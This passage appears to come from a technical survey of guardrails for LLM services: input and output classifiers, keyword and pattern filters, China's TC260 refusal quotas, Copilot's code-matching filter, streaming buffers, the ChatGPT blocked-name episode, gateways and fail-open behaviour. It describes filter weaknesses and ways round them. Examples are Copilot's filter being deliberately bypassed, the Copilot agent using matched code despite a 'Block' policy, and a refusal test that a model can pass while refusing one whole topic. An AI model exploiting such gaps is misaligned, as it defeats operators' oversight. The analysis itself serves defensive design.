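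Rebedea and colleagues tested the method on 231 messages to a bank, covering 77 types of request, and found that each canonical form needed at least three sample messages for good results. The test measured how well the toolkit recognises requests on a developer's list, but not how often a forbidden topic goes undetected because the customer raised it in an unusual way.

The toolkit also includes checks for harm, in which an LLM answers yes or no to a fixed question about the user's message or the model's reply. The published sample code for the reply check looks for the letters "no" in the LLM's verdict and approves the reply if they are absent, so "unknown" counts as a no and "maybe" counts as a yes. With checks on both the message and the reply, GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts, compared with 93% without them, and wrongly blocked 2% of helpful ones. But the researchers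 had picked the prompts with the highest harm ratings, so many of them were probably easy to recognise.

*Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, also lists security rails, which stop a model from running malicious code or making unsafe calls to other applications. These checks all add to the cost of an answer. A topic rule requires three LLM calls in sequence, which roughly triples the time and cost of a reply. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to use the toolkit alongside a model's own safety training wherever possible, especially for safety rules.

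### Rules set by a state

The Chinese state defines much of what generative AI services must not produce, whereas a company decides this in the OpenAI and NVIDIA cases. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other national regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services open to the public in mainland China and exempt systems that organisations use only internally. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that, among other things, promotes the overthrow of the socialist system, harms national security, or spreads discrimination, obscenity or harmful falsehoods. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that can influence public opinion.

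Like OpenAI's content policy, "core socialist values" was too general to run as software. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), supplied much of the missing detail. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes it as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and social order, and nine concern discrimination by, for example, ethnicity, region, gender or occupation. Providers must build a keyword library covering these 17. The other 14 include commercial violations, infringements of individual rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

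| Item | Figure | Status in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords in total | at least 10,000 | recommended |
| Keywords for each of the 8 political and social risks | at least 200 | recommended |
| Keywords for each of the 9 kinds of discrimination | at least 100 | recommended |
| Update of the library | at least weekly | recommended |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | at least 95% | required |
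| Refusals of questions the model should answer | at most 5% | required |

The third column matters because recommended items do not affect the overall assessment result. A provider with 6,000 keywords could still "fully meet" the requirements, but not if it had none on age discrimination, because coverage of all 17 risks is compulsory. The minimums for each risk add up to only 2,500 keywords. TC260 does not say how to divide the other 7,500 or publish the words themselves, so two providers can comply with very different lists.

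The last row of the table is unusual because it limits wrongful refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that a strict filter might block altogether. The questions must cover 13 areas, including China's political system, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. The provider then draws at least 300 at random, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

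This rules out refusing everything sensitive, but a model could still refuse every question on one topic. If a bank of 500 questions has 20 on ethnicity, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that refused all 12 and answered everything else would have a refusal rate of 4% and pass. The provider also writes the questions and can make them easy. The wording refers to refusals by the model, so it is unclear whether a block by a separate keyword filter would count.

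The document also requires providers to check what people type, using methods such as keywords and classifiers. If someone enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, the provider must take measures such as suspending the service. This makes false positives more harmful, because they tend to affect the same people repeatedly. A historian whose permitted questions keep matching a keyword could reach the daily limit in an afternoon.

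The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the figures in the table, but places them in an appendix marked "for reference". Providers now set their own limit on prohibited inputs and must announce it to users. The standard also extends keyword checks to models that run on a phone or other device, requiring output review and regular updates to the keyword library when the device is online. A catalogue entry lists the standard as recommended. The Georgetown University centre that published the English translation considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release models.

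### One set of rules for many uses

OpenAI argued in 2022 that a shared classifier spares developers the long work of building their own. Its figures on how rare some harmful content is strengthen that argument. At OpenAI's rate, an application with 10,000 prompts a day would receive about 620 hateful threats a year, and its operator would have to find them among 3.65 million prompts. Most operators could not collect enough examples of the rarest and most serious categories from their own traffic to train or test a classifier.

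Central rules also make results more consistent. When each developer had to implement the rule for the GPT-3 content filter, versions shared on OpenAI's forum treated the same scores differently. Central rules give auditors less to examine. TC260 asks for a separate result, with evidence, for every provision, and it requires the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legality assessments to sign in-house assessments. That would be difficult if every product team kept its own list. A central rule needs correcting only once. When OpenAI repaired the fault behind "black women.", no customer had to change anything.

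However, a fault in a central classifier also affects every application that relies on it until the fault is fixed. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, and operators who set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them even when an upgrade improves the model.

The more basic objection is that different uses need different rules. Markov and colleagues label "I will kill you" as violence but acknowledge that the same sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction. One of the endpoint's early users, Inworld, makes virtual characters, and a villain has to be able to threaten people. Markov and colleagues also provide some evidence that a classifier works best under the policy it was trained for. Jigsaw's Perspective beat OpenAI's classifier on comments labelled under Jigsaw's scheme, by 0.98 to 0.93 for toxicity and by 0.75 to 0.61 for threats, although the two companies'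 categories matched only approximately. OpenAI's classifier won in every comparable category on OpenAI's labels. This pattern did not always hold, since OpenAI's classifier also did better at detecting hate on two outside test sets it had not trained on.

People also disagree about the labels. Markov and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which the researchers, amateur annotators and expert annotators agreed only 14% of the time. If a company settles these disagreements by majority vote, the majority can outvote members of the group the text is about, and a central classifier then applies the majority's view everywhere it is used.

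A sensible compromise is to share the scores and let each operator choose the categories, thresholds and consequences. In the notation above, all operators use the same s_c, while C_p and τ_c belong to the policy. A publisher can then allow text with a violence score that a primary school would block. This works best for categories that nearly everyone defines the same way, such as sexual content involving minors, and less well for political speech or insults, where operators disagree about the definition. It also cannot distinguish between two uses of the same words within one application. If one pupil types "I will kill you" as a line for the school play and another types it as a message to a classmate, a classifier given only that sentence assigns both the same score, so no threshold can allow one and block the other.

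## 2022 to 2025: blocking and repairing answers by fixed patterns

Some of the things that operators want to keep out of answers have a definite form. A card number is a run of digits, copied code is a run of characters that already exists elsewhere, and a person's name is a short string. An output filter can search for these strings exactly, whereas a classifier has to estimate what a sentence means. How well the search works depends mostly on how closely the string corresponds to the harm the operator wants to prevent, which is closely for card numbers but poorly for names.

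### Card numbers and other personal data

Suppose a shop's chatbot summarises a customer's emails for a member of staff, and one of the emails contains a card number. The output filter first uses a regular expression to find runs of 13 to 19 digits, allowing for spaces or hyphens between them. It then strips out the separators and tests the checksum. If d₁ is the last digit, d₂ the one before it, and so on, the number passes when

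S = d₁ + g(d₂) + d₃ + g(d₄) + … is a multiple of 10,

where g doubles a digit and subtracts 9 if the result is above 9.

Payment companies publish the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. Doubling every second digit, starting with the 4, gives one 8 and seven 2s. The other eight digits are all 1, so the total is 30. The filter therefore replaces the number with "{CARD NUMBER}", and the member of staff can still read the rest of the summary. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the filter would not replace the number.

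The function g gives a different result for each of the ten digits, so changing any single digit makes the checksum fail. This catches typing errors, but it also means that if the model miscopies one digit of a real card number, the filter leaves the other 15 digits unmasked. An operator who worries more about leaks than about losing a few reference numbers could drop the checksum and mask every run of digits of the right length.

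For names and addresses, filters usually combine patterns with trained detectors. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models with a separate safety layer called Guard. Before any other check, Guard replaces names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and national identity numbers in prompts and answers with placeholders such as "[PERSON]". This keeps personal data out of the later stages. However, a later rule against mentioning a particular person cannot detect the name, and a reader cannot tell who owes money to whom in "[PERSON] owes [PERSON] 200 złoty".

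Software can also undo the masking. FINOS describes replacing a user's email address with a generic one before the model receives the question, then restoring the real address in the answer. The user gets a usable reply, and the model never processes the real address. The software has to store which generic address stands for which real one until the answer comes back, so the system still contains the personal data.

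### Copilot's filter for public code

GitHub Copilot already had a list of offensive words, but nobody could list by hand all the code that it might copy. GitHub first measured this copying in an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. A GitHub researcher searched the 453,780 Python suggestions Copilot had made by 7 May 2021 for overlaps of at least 60 "words" with the training code. The researcher counted each bracket or punctuation mark as a word and ignored spaces and line breaks. An average line of code has about ten such words, so the minimum overlap was roughly six lines.

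Only 473 suggestions, about one in a thousand, overlapped by that much. After the researcher removed near-repeats, 185 remained. Of these, 144 were repetitive filler, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing a common task. Even a fairly long minimum overlap therefore produced mostly matches that few people would call copying. The researcher counted the other 41 as recitations, or about one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot. Most of these were also widely copied code, with 35 appearing in more than a hundred files. One was the GNU General Public License, a software licence whose text anyone may reproduce, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in the training data.

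In June 2022 GitHub gave users an option to block code suggestions that match public code. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes a match as at least 150 characters long, ignoring whitespace. According to the company's current documentation, the software compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub says that typically under 1% of suggestions match.

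The *Preview* also gives an example of conventional code, the standard line that starts a web page built with React, a popular code library. Thousands of files contain this exact line. At 65 characters, it is too short to trigger the rule alone. But the surrounding code also counts, and many React programs begin similarly, so the filter could still block an ordinary suggestion.

The index causes further errors. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it can lack code published last week and still contain code that has been deleted. It also leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. A suggestion that passes the filter may therefore still be a copy of existing code.

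In August 2023, GitHub (2023) announced a test version that could show programmers where matching code appeared and under which licences, instead of blocking it. GitHub had promised to indemnify business customers who blocked matches, and it extended the promise to customers who allowed matches and complied with the licences shown.

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that Copilot's coding agent, which works on a programming task in the background, does not support blocking. If a company has set its policy to "Block", the agent uses the matching code anyway, and GitHub highlights the match in the session log with a link to the original. A manager who chose "Block" to keep such code out of the company's products therefore depends on somebody reading the logs.

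### Near copies

An exact-match filter misses near-copies that a person would recognize. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They built a strict filter for GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models whose training data is public. Before the model wrote each token, the filter checked whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from an index of the training data. If so, the filter blocked the token, and the model had to choose another.

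The index covered sequences that occurred at least ten times in the training data, and the filter was certain to stop all of them. The index was small enough to be practical, at about 1.6 gigabytes for 800 gigabytes of text. The researchers gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data and had them continue. With the filter on, the continuations were much less similar to the originals on average, but some were still so close that a reader would consider them copies, because the filter had changed only a few tokens.

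In a separate comparison without the filter, Ippolito and colleagues counted near copies as well as exact ones, which in the worst case doubled the total. They defined a near copy as a continuation that scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose the cut-off by looking at examples, and they caution that people might not regard every text above it as a copy. The doubling is therefore a rough figure, but near copies would probably still be too common to ignore under a better measure.

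Ippolito and colleagues also found that, even with its filter switched on, Copilot sometimes produced nearly verbatim text in response to ordinary prompts, and that people could deliberately get past the filter. GitHub now tells users that the filter also withholds a "near match", so the current version may do better. But as Ippolito and colleagues point out, a filter that blocks looser matches would also wrongly block more original text. In Copilot's case, much of that text would probably be conventional code like the React line.

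### Answers that appear as the model writes them

Chatbots usually stream their answers, so the user can read the beginning while the model is still writing the rest. This makes output filtering harder, because part of a forbidden string may appear on the screen before the filter can recognise it. FINOS advises operators who filter output to turn streaming off or accept the risk that users will read text before the filter has checked it.

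For patterns of limited length, a better solution is to delay the text slightly. Suppose no pattern can match more than L characters, and the filter has checked n characters so far. Any match that is still incomplete must end at character n + 1 or later, so it cannot begin before character n − L + 2. The software can therefore safely show everything up to character n − L + 1 and hold back the last L − 1 characters.

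The filter must hold back at least the latest L − 1 characters. If it holds back fewer, and those L − 1 characters are the start of an L-character match, the first of them will already be on the screen when the match is complete.

A 16-digit card number written in groups of four has three spaces, so L is 19 and the filter must hold back 18 characters. The user sees none of the first 18 characters before the 19th completes the pattern and the filter masks the whole number. If the filter held back only four characters, the user would already have seen 12 of the 16 digits by then. A rule that also checks that no digit follows the number needs one more character to decide, so the filter must hold back 19.

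Developers can easily choose too small a buffer. *Beyond Simple Forwarding*, by a developer who writes as spacewander, gives an example in which the forbidden phrase is "bad content" and the text arrives in pieces. The first piece ends in "bad c". The software holds back the last six characters, and the next piece completes the phrase before any of it reaches the user. This works only because the text happens to break there. If the first piece had ended in "bad conten", the software would have held back only "conten", and the user would already have seen "bad". The phrase has 11 characters, so the buffer needs to hold ten.

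The table shows the delay for several kinds of check, assuming that the model writes 200 characters a second.

| What the filter looks for | Characters held back | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The name "David Mayer" (11 characters) | 10 | 0.05 seconds |
| A card number with spaces (19) | 18 | 0.09 seconds |
| A 150-character run of copied code, without spaces | 149 | about 0.75 seconds |
| The overall meaning of a 3,000-character answer | all | 15 seconds |

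The last row is different because a classifier that judges a whole answer has no L. An answer might quote an insulting claim about a group in its first paragraph and refute it in its last. That answer is acceptable under the OpenAI policy described in the previous section, but a filter that had received only the first paragraph might well block it. A harmless opening can also lead to a forbidden conclusion. The operator therefore has to wait for the complete answer to be sure of judging it correctly before the user reads any of it.

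Some systems compromise by checking one piece at a time. Guard, the Polish safety layer, holds back each sentence until it has checked it. At the first violation, it stops the stream and replaces the answer with a refusal. spacewander defends this kind of approach by arguing that unsafe content is usually local, so a filter can recognize it without seeing the whole answer. That is reasonable for slurs and phone numbers, but less convincing for a false account of someone's career, where each sentence may be unremarkable on its own.

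### Showing text and then withdrawing it

An operator can also show the text immediately, check it at the same time, and remove the answer if it fails. FINOS presents this as an alternative to turning off streaming, and advises operators to consider how sensitive the information is and who will read it.

Microsoft offered a version of this to customers who use OpenAI's models through its cloud service. By default, the service buffers an answer and filters it before sending it. In *asynchronous* mode, it sends the text immediately and reports violations afterwards. In November 2023, Microsoft warned that customers in this mode might receive some harmful text that the default mode would have stopped, and it restricted the mode to approved customers. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose answers kept stalling reported that they arrived at "lightning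 speed" after switching to asynchronous filtering.

In a mirrored copy of its documentation, Microsoft promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is more than fifty times the length of a card number, so the user would have had several seconds to read the number or copy it. Microsoft also warns that its copyright protection for customers may not cover copied material that the filter flags only after sending it, so customers who choose the faster mode accept some of the legal risk.

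ChatGPT provided a public example in November 2024. When users asked it "Who is David Mayer?", it began to answer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it stopped partway through, and the text already on the screen was replaced by an error message, "I'm unable to produce a response." A ten-character buffer would have kept the full name off the screen, but users would still have seen the answer break off for no apparent reason.

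### From a bad answer to a new pattern

The name was on a blocklist, and the episode shows how operators use patterns to repair a model's mistakes. Usually, someone reports a bad answer, and the operator writes a pattern that matches it and releases the pattern. Other people then run into side effects, and the operator eventually narrows the pattern or removes it.

Operators have good reason to work this way because a new pattern requires no retraining, can take effect as soon as they release it, and adds little delay to each answer. GitHub allows only 10 to 20 milliseconds to search for matching code in an index of billions of files.

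A pattern also gives the same result for the same string every time, so anyone can test whether the filter is working. GitHub suggests that users of its code-matching feature ask Copilot for FizzBuzz, a common programming exercise, and check that the log reports a match. Finally, an operator can undo a pattern by deleting it, whereas undoing a round of training usually means going back to an older model.

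### The names ChatGPT would not write

The first known case began when ChatGPT falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. He was actually a whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

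OpenAI seems to have filtered Brian Hood's name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that a reader noticed ChatGPT breaking on the name about a month after the threat, and Ars Technica's reporters ran into the same block in mid-2023. OpenAI has not confirmed when or why it added the name, but the timing makes a connection to the threat very likely.

Blocking a person's name is a poor way to block a false statement about them. The pattern "Brian Hood" blocks the false claim that he went to prison, but it also blocks the true account of what he did and anything about other people called Brian Hood. An answer that calls him only "the mayor" could still repeat the false claim and pass. Adding words to the pattern would not help much. A rule that blocked the name only near "bribery" would allow answers about the other Brian Hoods, but true and false accounts of this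 one would probably both mention bribery. A filter would have to determine who did what to tell those accounts apart, which a fixed pattern cannot do.

The block applied to ChatGPT and not to the model behind it. Ars Technica found that the names had no effect when developers used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. This suggests that the filter was a separate check in the chatbot, and it means the repair did nothing for people who used other applications built on the same models.

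Most users learned about the blocks only in late November 2024, when "David Mayer" attracted attention on Reddit. People began testing other names, and 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* lists six names. The table gives these six and, for comparison, Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation.

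| Name | Known complaint about ChatGPT | Status on 3 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over a false bribery claim | Blocked |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote about a false harassment claim; did not sue | Blocked |
| Guido Scorza | Wrote about having his data deleted under EU law | Blocked |
| Jonathan Zittrain | None known | Blocked |
| David Faber | None known | Blocked |
| David Mayer | None known | Unblocked |
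| Mark Walters | Sued over a false embezzlement claim | Not blocked |

Ars Technica inferred that the names were listed because of complaints about invented facts. Techdirt called this speculation, and the table partly supports that criticism. Zittrain told reporters he had no idea why his name was there, and ChatGPT wrote Walters's name even though he had sued. Complaints probably explain Hood and Turley, and a deletion request may explain Scorza. The evidence does not support a single rule for the whole list.

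OpenAI only partly explained the case. It first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people "to protect their privacy". Later it said of David Mayer that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", without identifying the tool or saying what caused the mistake. Some users suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he said he had not asked for his name to be removed. Others pointed to a theatre historian of the same name who died in 2023, and whom official agencies had confused with a Chechen militant. There is no direct evidence for either theory. OpenAI removed the block quickly, which is consistent with its account of an error.

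Reports also differed on whether the filter checked the question or the answer. 404 Media found that the chat ended if the name appeared anywhere in the prompt, but a participant in *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, noted that ChatGPT sometimes responded. An output filter would explain both, because nearly every answer to a question about David Mayer repeats his name. The filter would stop those answers and pass the few that left the name out. The half-written answers that vanished from users' screens also suggest that the filter checked the output.

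The side effects fell mostly on people with no part in the original disputes. In an example from Ars Technica, a teacher asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. ChatGPT would fail, and the teacher could not tell from the error message which of the thirty names had caused the problem. A block could also stop ChatGPT from discussing a web page that mentioned one of the names, and Ars Technica warned that people could exploit this to interrupt someone else's session. A list of strings cannot distinguish between people who share a name. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs a way to do so.

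Removing a block is technically the easiest part of the cycle, but somebody has to decide to do it. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" about a week after users first asked about it on Reddit, by which time newspapers in several countries were covering the story. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error afterwards. One was David Faber, whose block a forum user had mentioned four months earlier with less publicity. The block on Hood's name had lasted about a year and a half.

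In that time OpenAI had moved most ChatGPT users to newer models. While the block stayed in place, ordinary users could not find out whether these models repeated the false claim about him. An operator could avoid this by recording the bad answer behind each pattern, testing every new model with the filter off on the question that produced it, and deleting the pattern once the model reliably answers correctly.

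## 2023 to 2025: one gateway for many applications

OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name seems to have been built into ChatGPT, so other applications built on the same models did not have it. Any organisation that builds filters separately into each application has this problem. A bank might run forty applications on language models, including a customer chatbot, a complaint summariser and a programming assistant. If it discovers that its card-number pattern misses 15-digit cards, forty teams have to correct their own copies, and somebody has to check that they did.

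With a gateway, the bank has only one copy to correct. Every application sends its requests to the gateway, which checks them, forwards them to a model and checks the answers before returning them.

### Suppliers and logs

The case for a gateway is stronger if the bank buys models from several suppliers. If forty applications can each use any of three suppliers, developers may have to fit filters to 40 × 3 = 120 connections. A gateway has 40 connections to the applications and three to the suppliers, and developers fit one set of filters to the gateway itself.

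The suppliers' own safety features also differ. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao attributes this to the companies' different philosophies, tolerance for risk and legal obligations. Liao was announcing a product from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, but the point doesn't depend on the product. A developer who changes models also changes what the model will refuse. Software sometimes makes this change automatically. *From Regex to GPU* (2026), by Traefik, another gateway vendor, describes resending a request to a second supplier when the first is overloaded or down. If the filters are in the gateway, the same rules apply to both suppliers.

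The third reason for using one gateway is that it keeps a single log. Cloudflare's gateway attaches the identifier of the original request to each safety check, so an investigator can find the prompt, the verdict and the answer together. FINOS adds that some problems, such as a coordinated attempt to overload the system, show up only in statistics over many requests. These would be hard to see in forty separate logs. The drawback is that one store now holds much of what the bank's customers and staff have typed into any of the forty applications, and the bank has to protect it accordingly.

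A shared log also lets an operator test a rule on real traffic before it blocks anyone. However, according to agentgateway, a gateway with a log-only mode, an outside checker adds the same delay and cost whether or not the gateway acts on its verdict.

### What the gateway reads

An application queries a model by sending a web request. The request's header contains a key that identifies the caller, and its body contains the model's name, the messages so far, and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. The gateway reads the body of the request and, later, the body of the reply.

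The gateway may receive much less information than the application has. Suppose someone at a bank asks an internal assistant, "What does Maria Nowak earn?" The question is routine from a payroll clerk but not from a colleague at the next desk. The assistant has the user's login, but the gateway receives the user's identity only if the assistant passes it on, for example as a user number in the header. The gateway also receives no information about what happens to the answer afterwards, such as the clerk pasting it into an email.

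Some of the text that does pass through goes unchecked. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, which documents the filter built into its Azure cloud service, says the filter looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in the latest user message. AWS lets developers mark the user's own words so that its filter skips system instructions, search results and earlier conversation. This helps when an instruction such as "Never explain how to make a weapon" might set off a rule about weapons, but it also leaves the search results unchecked. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter also skips reasoning, the text that some models write while working towards an answer. Cloudflare's filter reads the web address of a generated image but does not fetch the image.

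Documents can also leave the bank when it makes its files searchable. To do this, it may send their full text to an outside service that converts each passage into numbers representing its meaning. A gateway that handles only chat requests never receives those files. FINOS recommends removing private information before this step, and notes that slow, thorough checks are practical there because no user is waiting.

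### From cheap checks to costly ones

Suppose a bank employee asks for a summary of a customer's complaint, and the complaint contains a card number. In the order Traefik describes, the gateway first verifies the caller's identity. It then estimates how many tokens the request will use, and rejects it if the caller would exceed a limit. The limit is on tokens because model suppliers charge by the token, and an hourly limit on requests would count a one-line question the same as a 300-page document.

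The gateway next uses regular expressions to mask the card number, which takes under a millisecond on its own processor. A trained detector for names and other personal data takes about 200 milliseconds. The request then goes to classifiers that need graphics processors, and then to the model. When the answer comes back, the gateway uses another set of patterns to check it for internal network addresses, and a classifier can compare it with the documents it should be based on. Finally, the gateway records the number of tokens actually used. Traefik sends any actions that the model requests through a separate gate.

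The usual explanation for this order is that a cheap check can reject a request before an expensive one has to run. Let check A cost c_A per request and stop a share q_A of requests, and let c_B and q_B be the same figures for check B. If the two checks stop requests independently, the average cost per request is

A first: c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B;

B first: c_B + (1 − q_B)c_A.

Running A first therefore takes less compute when c_A/q_A < c_B/q_B. A pattern check nearly always meets this condition, but the reduction is small when most traffic is harmless. If a pattern check uses 1 unit of compute and stops 0.5% of requests, and a classifier uses 500 units and stops 2% (invented figures), running the patterns first uses 498.5 units per request and running the classifier first uses about 501.

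Masking is a better reason than cost to run the patterns early. If the classifier or the model belongs to an outside company, the gateway has to mask the card number before sending the text on.

### In series and in parallel

Checks that run one after another add their delays together. Checks that run at the same time take as long as the slowest one:

series: T = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_n;

parallel: T = max(t₁, t₂, …, t_n).

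The gateway can run several classifiers in parallel because each only reads the text and returns a verdict. Masking changes the text, so it has to finish before any check that needs the masked version starts. A gateway can also start the model call while the input classifiers are running. Hadrian's *Guardrails*, the documentation for another gateway, calls this concurrent mode. If a check fails first, the gateway cancels the model call. If the model finishes first, the gateway holds the answer until the verdict arrives.

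The following figures are illustrative. Identity checks, pattern matching and masking together take 206 milliseconds, and three input classifiers take 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds. The model takes 3,000 milliseconds to write its whole answer, and the output check takes 500 milliseconds.

| Arrangement | Calculation (milliseconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifiers in series | 206 + 100 + 200 + 500 + 3,000 + 500 | 4,506 |
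| Input classifiers in parallel | 206 + 500 + 3,000 + 500 | 4,206 |
| Input classifiers in parallel with the model | 206 + 3,000 + 500 | 3,706 |

In the last row, the input classifiers add no delay because the model takes longer than any of them. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, recommends this arrangement to customers who cannot wait for an input check. But the customer may pay for an answer that the gateway then discards. The model's supplier also receives the prompt before the check finishes, so this arrangement is unsuitable for checks meant to keep information inside the company.

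Putting average times into the formula also somewhat underestimates how long parallel checks take, because the gateway has to wait for the slowest check on each request. If each of three checks independently takes more than a second on 1% of requests, about 3% of requests wait more than a second (1 − 0.99³).

Real delays vary. Traefik gives minimum times of 30 to 200 milliseconds for a set of NVIDIA classifiers, and Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* puts its own check at about 500 milliseconds per request. The developer Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, measured 1 to 1.5 seconds of added delay with a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These figures come from different hardware and texts, so they don't show which classifier is fastest. Arora also questions whether the delay is worth it when the model behind the filter has already learned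 to refuse harmful requests. For general harms, the answer depends on how often the filter catches something the model would have answered. The objection is weaker for an organisation's own rules, such as a bank's ban on investment advice, which a model supplier's training would not normally cover.

### Cloudflare's gateway

Cloudflare runs Llama Guard 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's classifier, on its own network. The operator can set each of 13 categories of harm, such as violent crime, defamation and hate, to ignore, flag or block, with separate settings for prompts and responses. In Liao's example, a user asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data without getting caught. Llama Guard classifies the request under non-violent crimes, and the user gets a message that the prompt is blocked.

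Cloudflare splits long texts into pieces and checks each one separately. This covers the whole text, but a piece may seem to mean something different without the paragraph before it.

Streamed answers are a weak point for output blocking. Cloudflare's gateway has two sets of web addresses that applications can call. On the first, the gateway collects the whole answer and checks it before delivering it in one go. On the second, it streams the answer to the user, checks it and logs the result, but blocks nothing. A developer who switched from the first to the second could lose output blocking while the settings page still showed every category as "block".

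### The Polish Guard proxy

Cloudflare lists eight languages that its classifier supports, not including Polish. The six Polish institutions behind PLLuM trained Guard's classifiers on Polish text, with funding from the country's digital ministry. Like Cloudflare's gateway, Guard is a proxy. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so developers can point an existing application at it without changing the code. Guard detects the language of each text and chooses the checks to match.

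After masking personal data, Guard applies word lists, patterns and three classifiers that detect harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. The classifiers are small trained additions to one Polish language model, which saves memory. Kocoń and colleagues point out that operators can cover another kind of risk by training another addition, without stopping the service.

When an application does not need streaming, Guard can also repair an answer. It checks the complete text, and if a check fails, it has the LLM rewrite the offending passage and then runs the checks again. A user who wanted a summary of a heated online argument might get one with the worst insults paraphrased, where a simpler filter would have blocked the summary. Repaired answers take longest because each repair needs another model call and another round of checks.

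Kocoń and colleagues tested the three classifiers on texts held back from training.

| Classifier | Share of flags that were correct | Share of unsafe texts found |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 91% | 94% |
| Erotic content | 88% | 86% |
| Verbal aggression | 64% | 68% |

The aggression classifier is clearly the weakest, and its published results are inconsistent. The reported F1 score is 0.76, but the two percentages in the last row give 0.66. Either one of the three figures is wrong or the researchers calculated them in different ways.

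The team also tested Guard as a whole, on 1,000 prompts it should stop and 600 it should allow. An independent ethics board wrote the prompts, and the team never trained on them. The reported figures are consistent with each other if Guard stopped about 92% of the forbidden prompts and passed 95% of the permitted ones, which would mean about 80 misses and 30 wrongful blocks. Because the team ran the same test regularly during development, it may have unintentionally tuned the system to these prompts, so Guard could perform worse on new ones.

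Kocoń and colleagues conclude that Guard cuts unsafe answers by "an order of magnitude". Stopping 92% would do that if the model answered every forbidden prompt it received. But PLLuM's chat models have their own safety training and would presumably refuse many of them. If the prompts that get past Guard are also the ones the model tends to answer, the real reduction is smaller. The published results don't include a test of the same 1,600 prompts without Guard, which would show the actual reduction.

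### Filters inside the cloud service

Microsoft built its filter into Azure, the service that runs the models, and switched it on by default for nearly all of them. Classifiers grade each prompt and answer as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories. Customers can choose the level at which blocking starts, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off.

An application that calls one of these models directly still gets the filter, because the model and the filter are behind the same address. But Azure's filter covers only models on Azure. A bank that also buys from two other suppliers has three sets of categories and three logs, the problem that led organisations to use gateways.

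Amazon Bedrock combines the two designs. The customer writes the rules, as on a gateway, and AWS applies them inside the service that runs the model. AWS checks each input against all the customer's policies in parallel. For a long time, the rules applied only to calls that specified them.

### When the filter itself breaks

If a classifier on another server crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, the gateway must either block the request without a verdict (fail closed) or let it through without one (fail open).

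MuleSoft, whose software connects business applications, offers a gateway policy that sends text to Amazon's filter and waits up to five seconds by default for a verdict. If none arrives, the policy rejects the request unless the operator has set it to let traffic through. Other products handle this differently.

| Product | What happens without a verdict |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare, any category set to block | Stops the request |
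| Cloudflare, category set to flag | Lets it through unchecked |
| Microsoft's Azure filter, in 2024 | Lets it through with an error note |
| Traefik, checks in parallel | Stops the request if any check fails |
| Hadrian | Stops the request unless the operator chooses otherwise |
| MuleSoft | Stops the request unless the operator chooses otherwise |

Azure includes the error note in the data it returns to the application, and Microsoft advises developers to check for it. An application that ignores the note will show users unfiltered text, and nobody will notice until that text causes a problem.

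Let p be the share of requests that are forbidden, H the harm from letting one through, and C the cost of turning away a permitted request. During an outage, failing closed is better when

pH > (1 − p)C.

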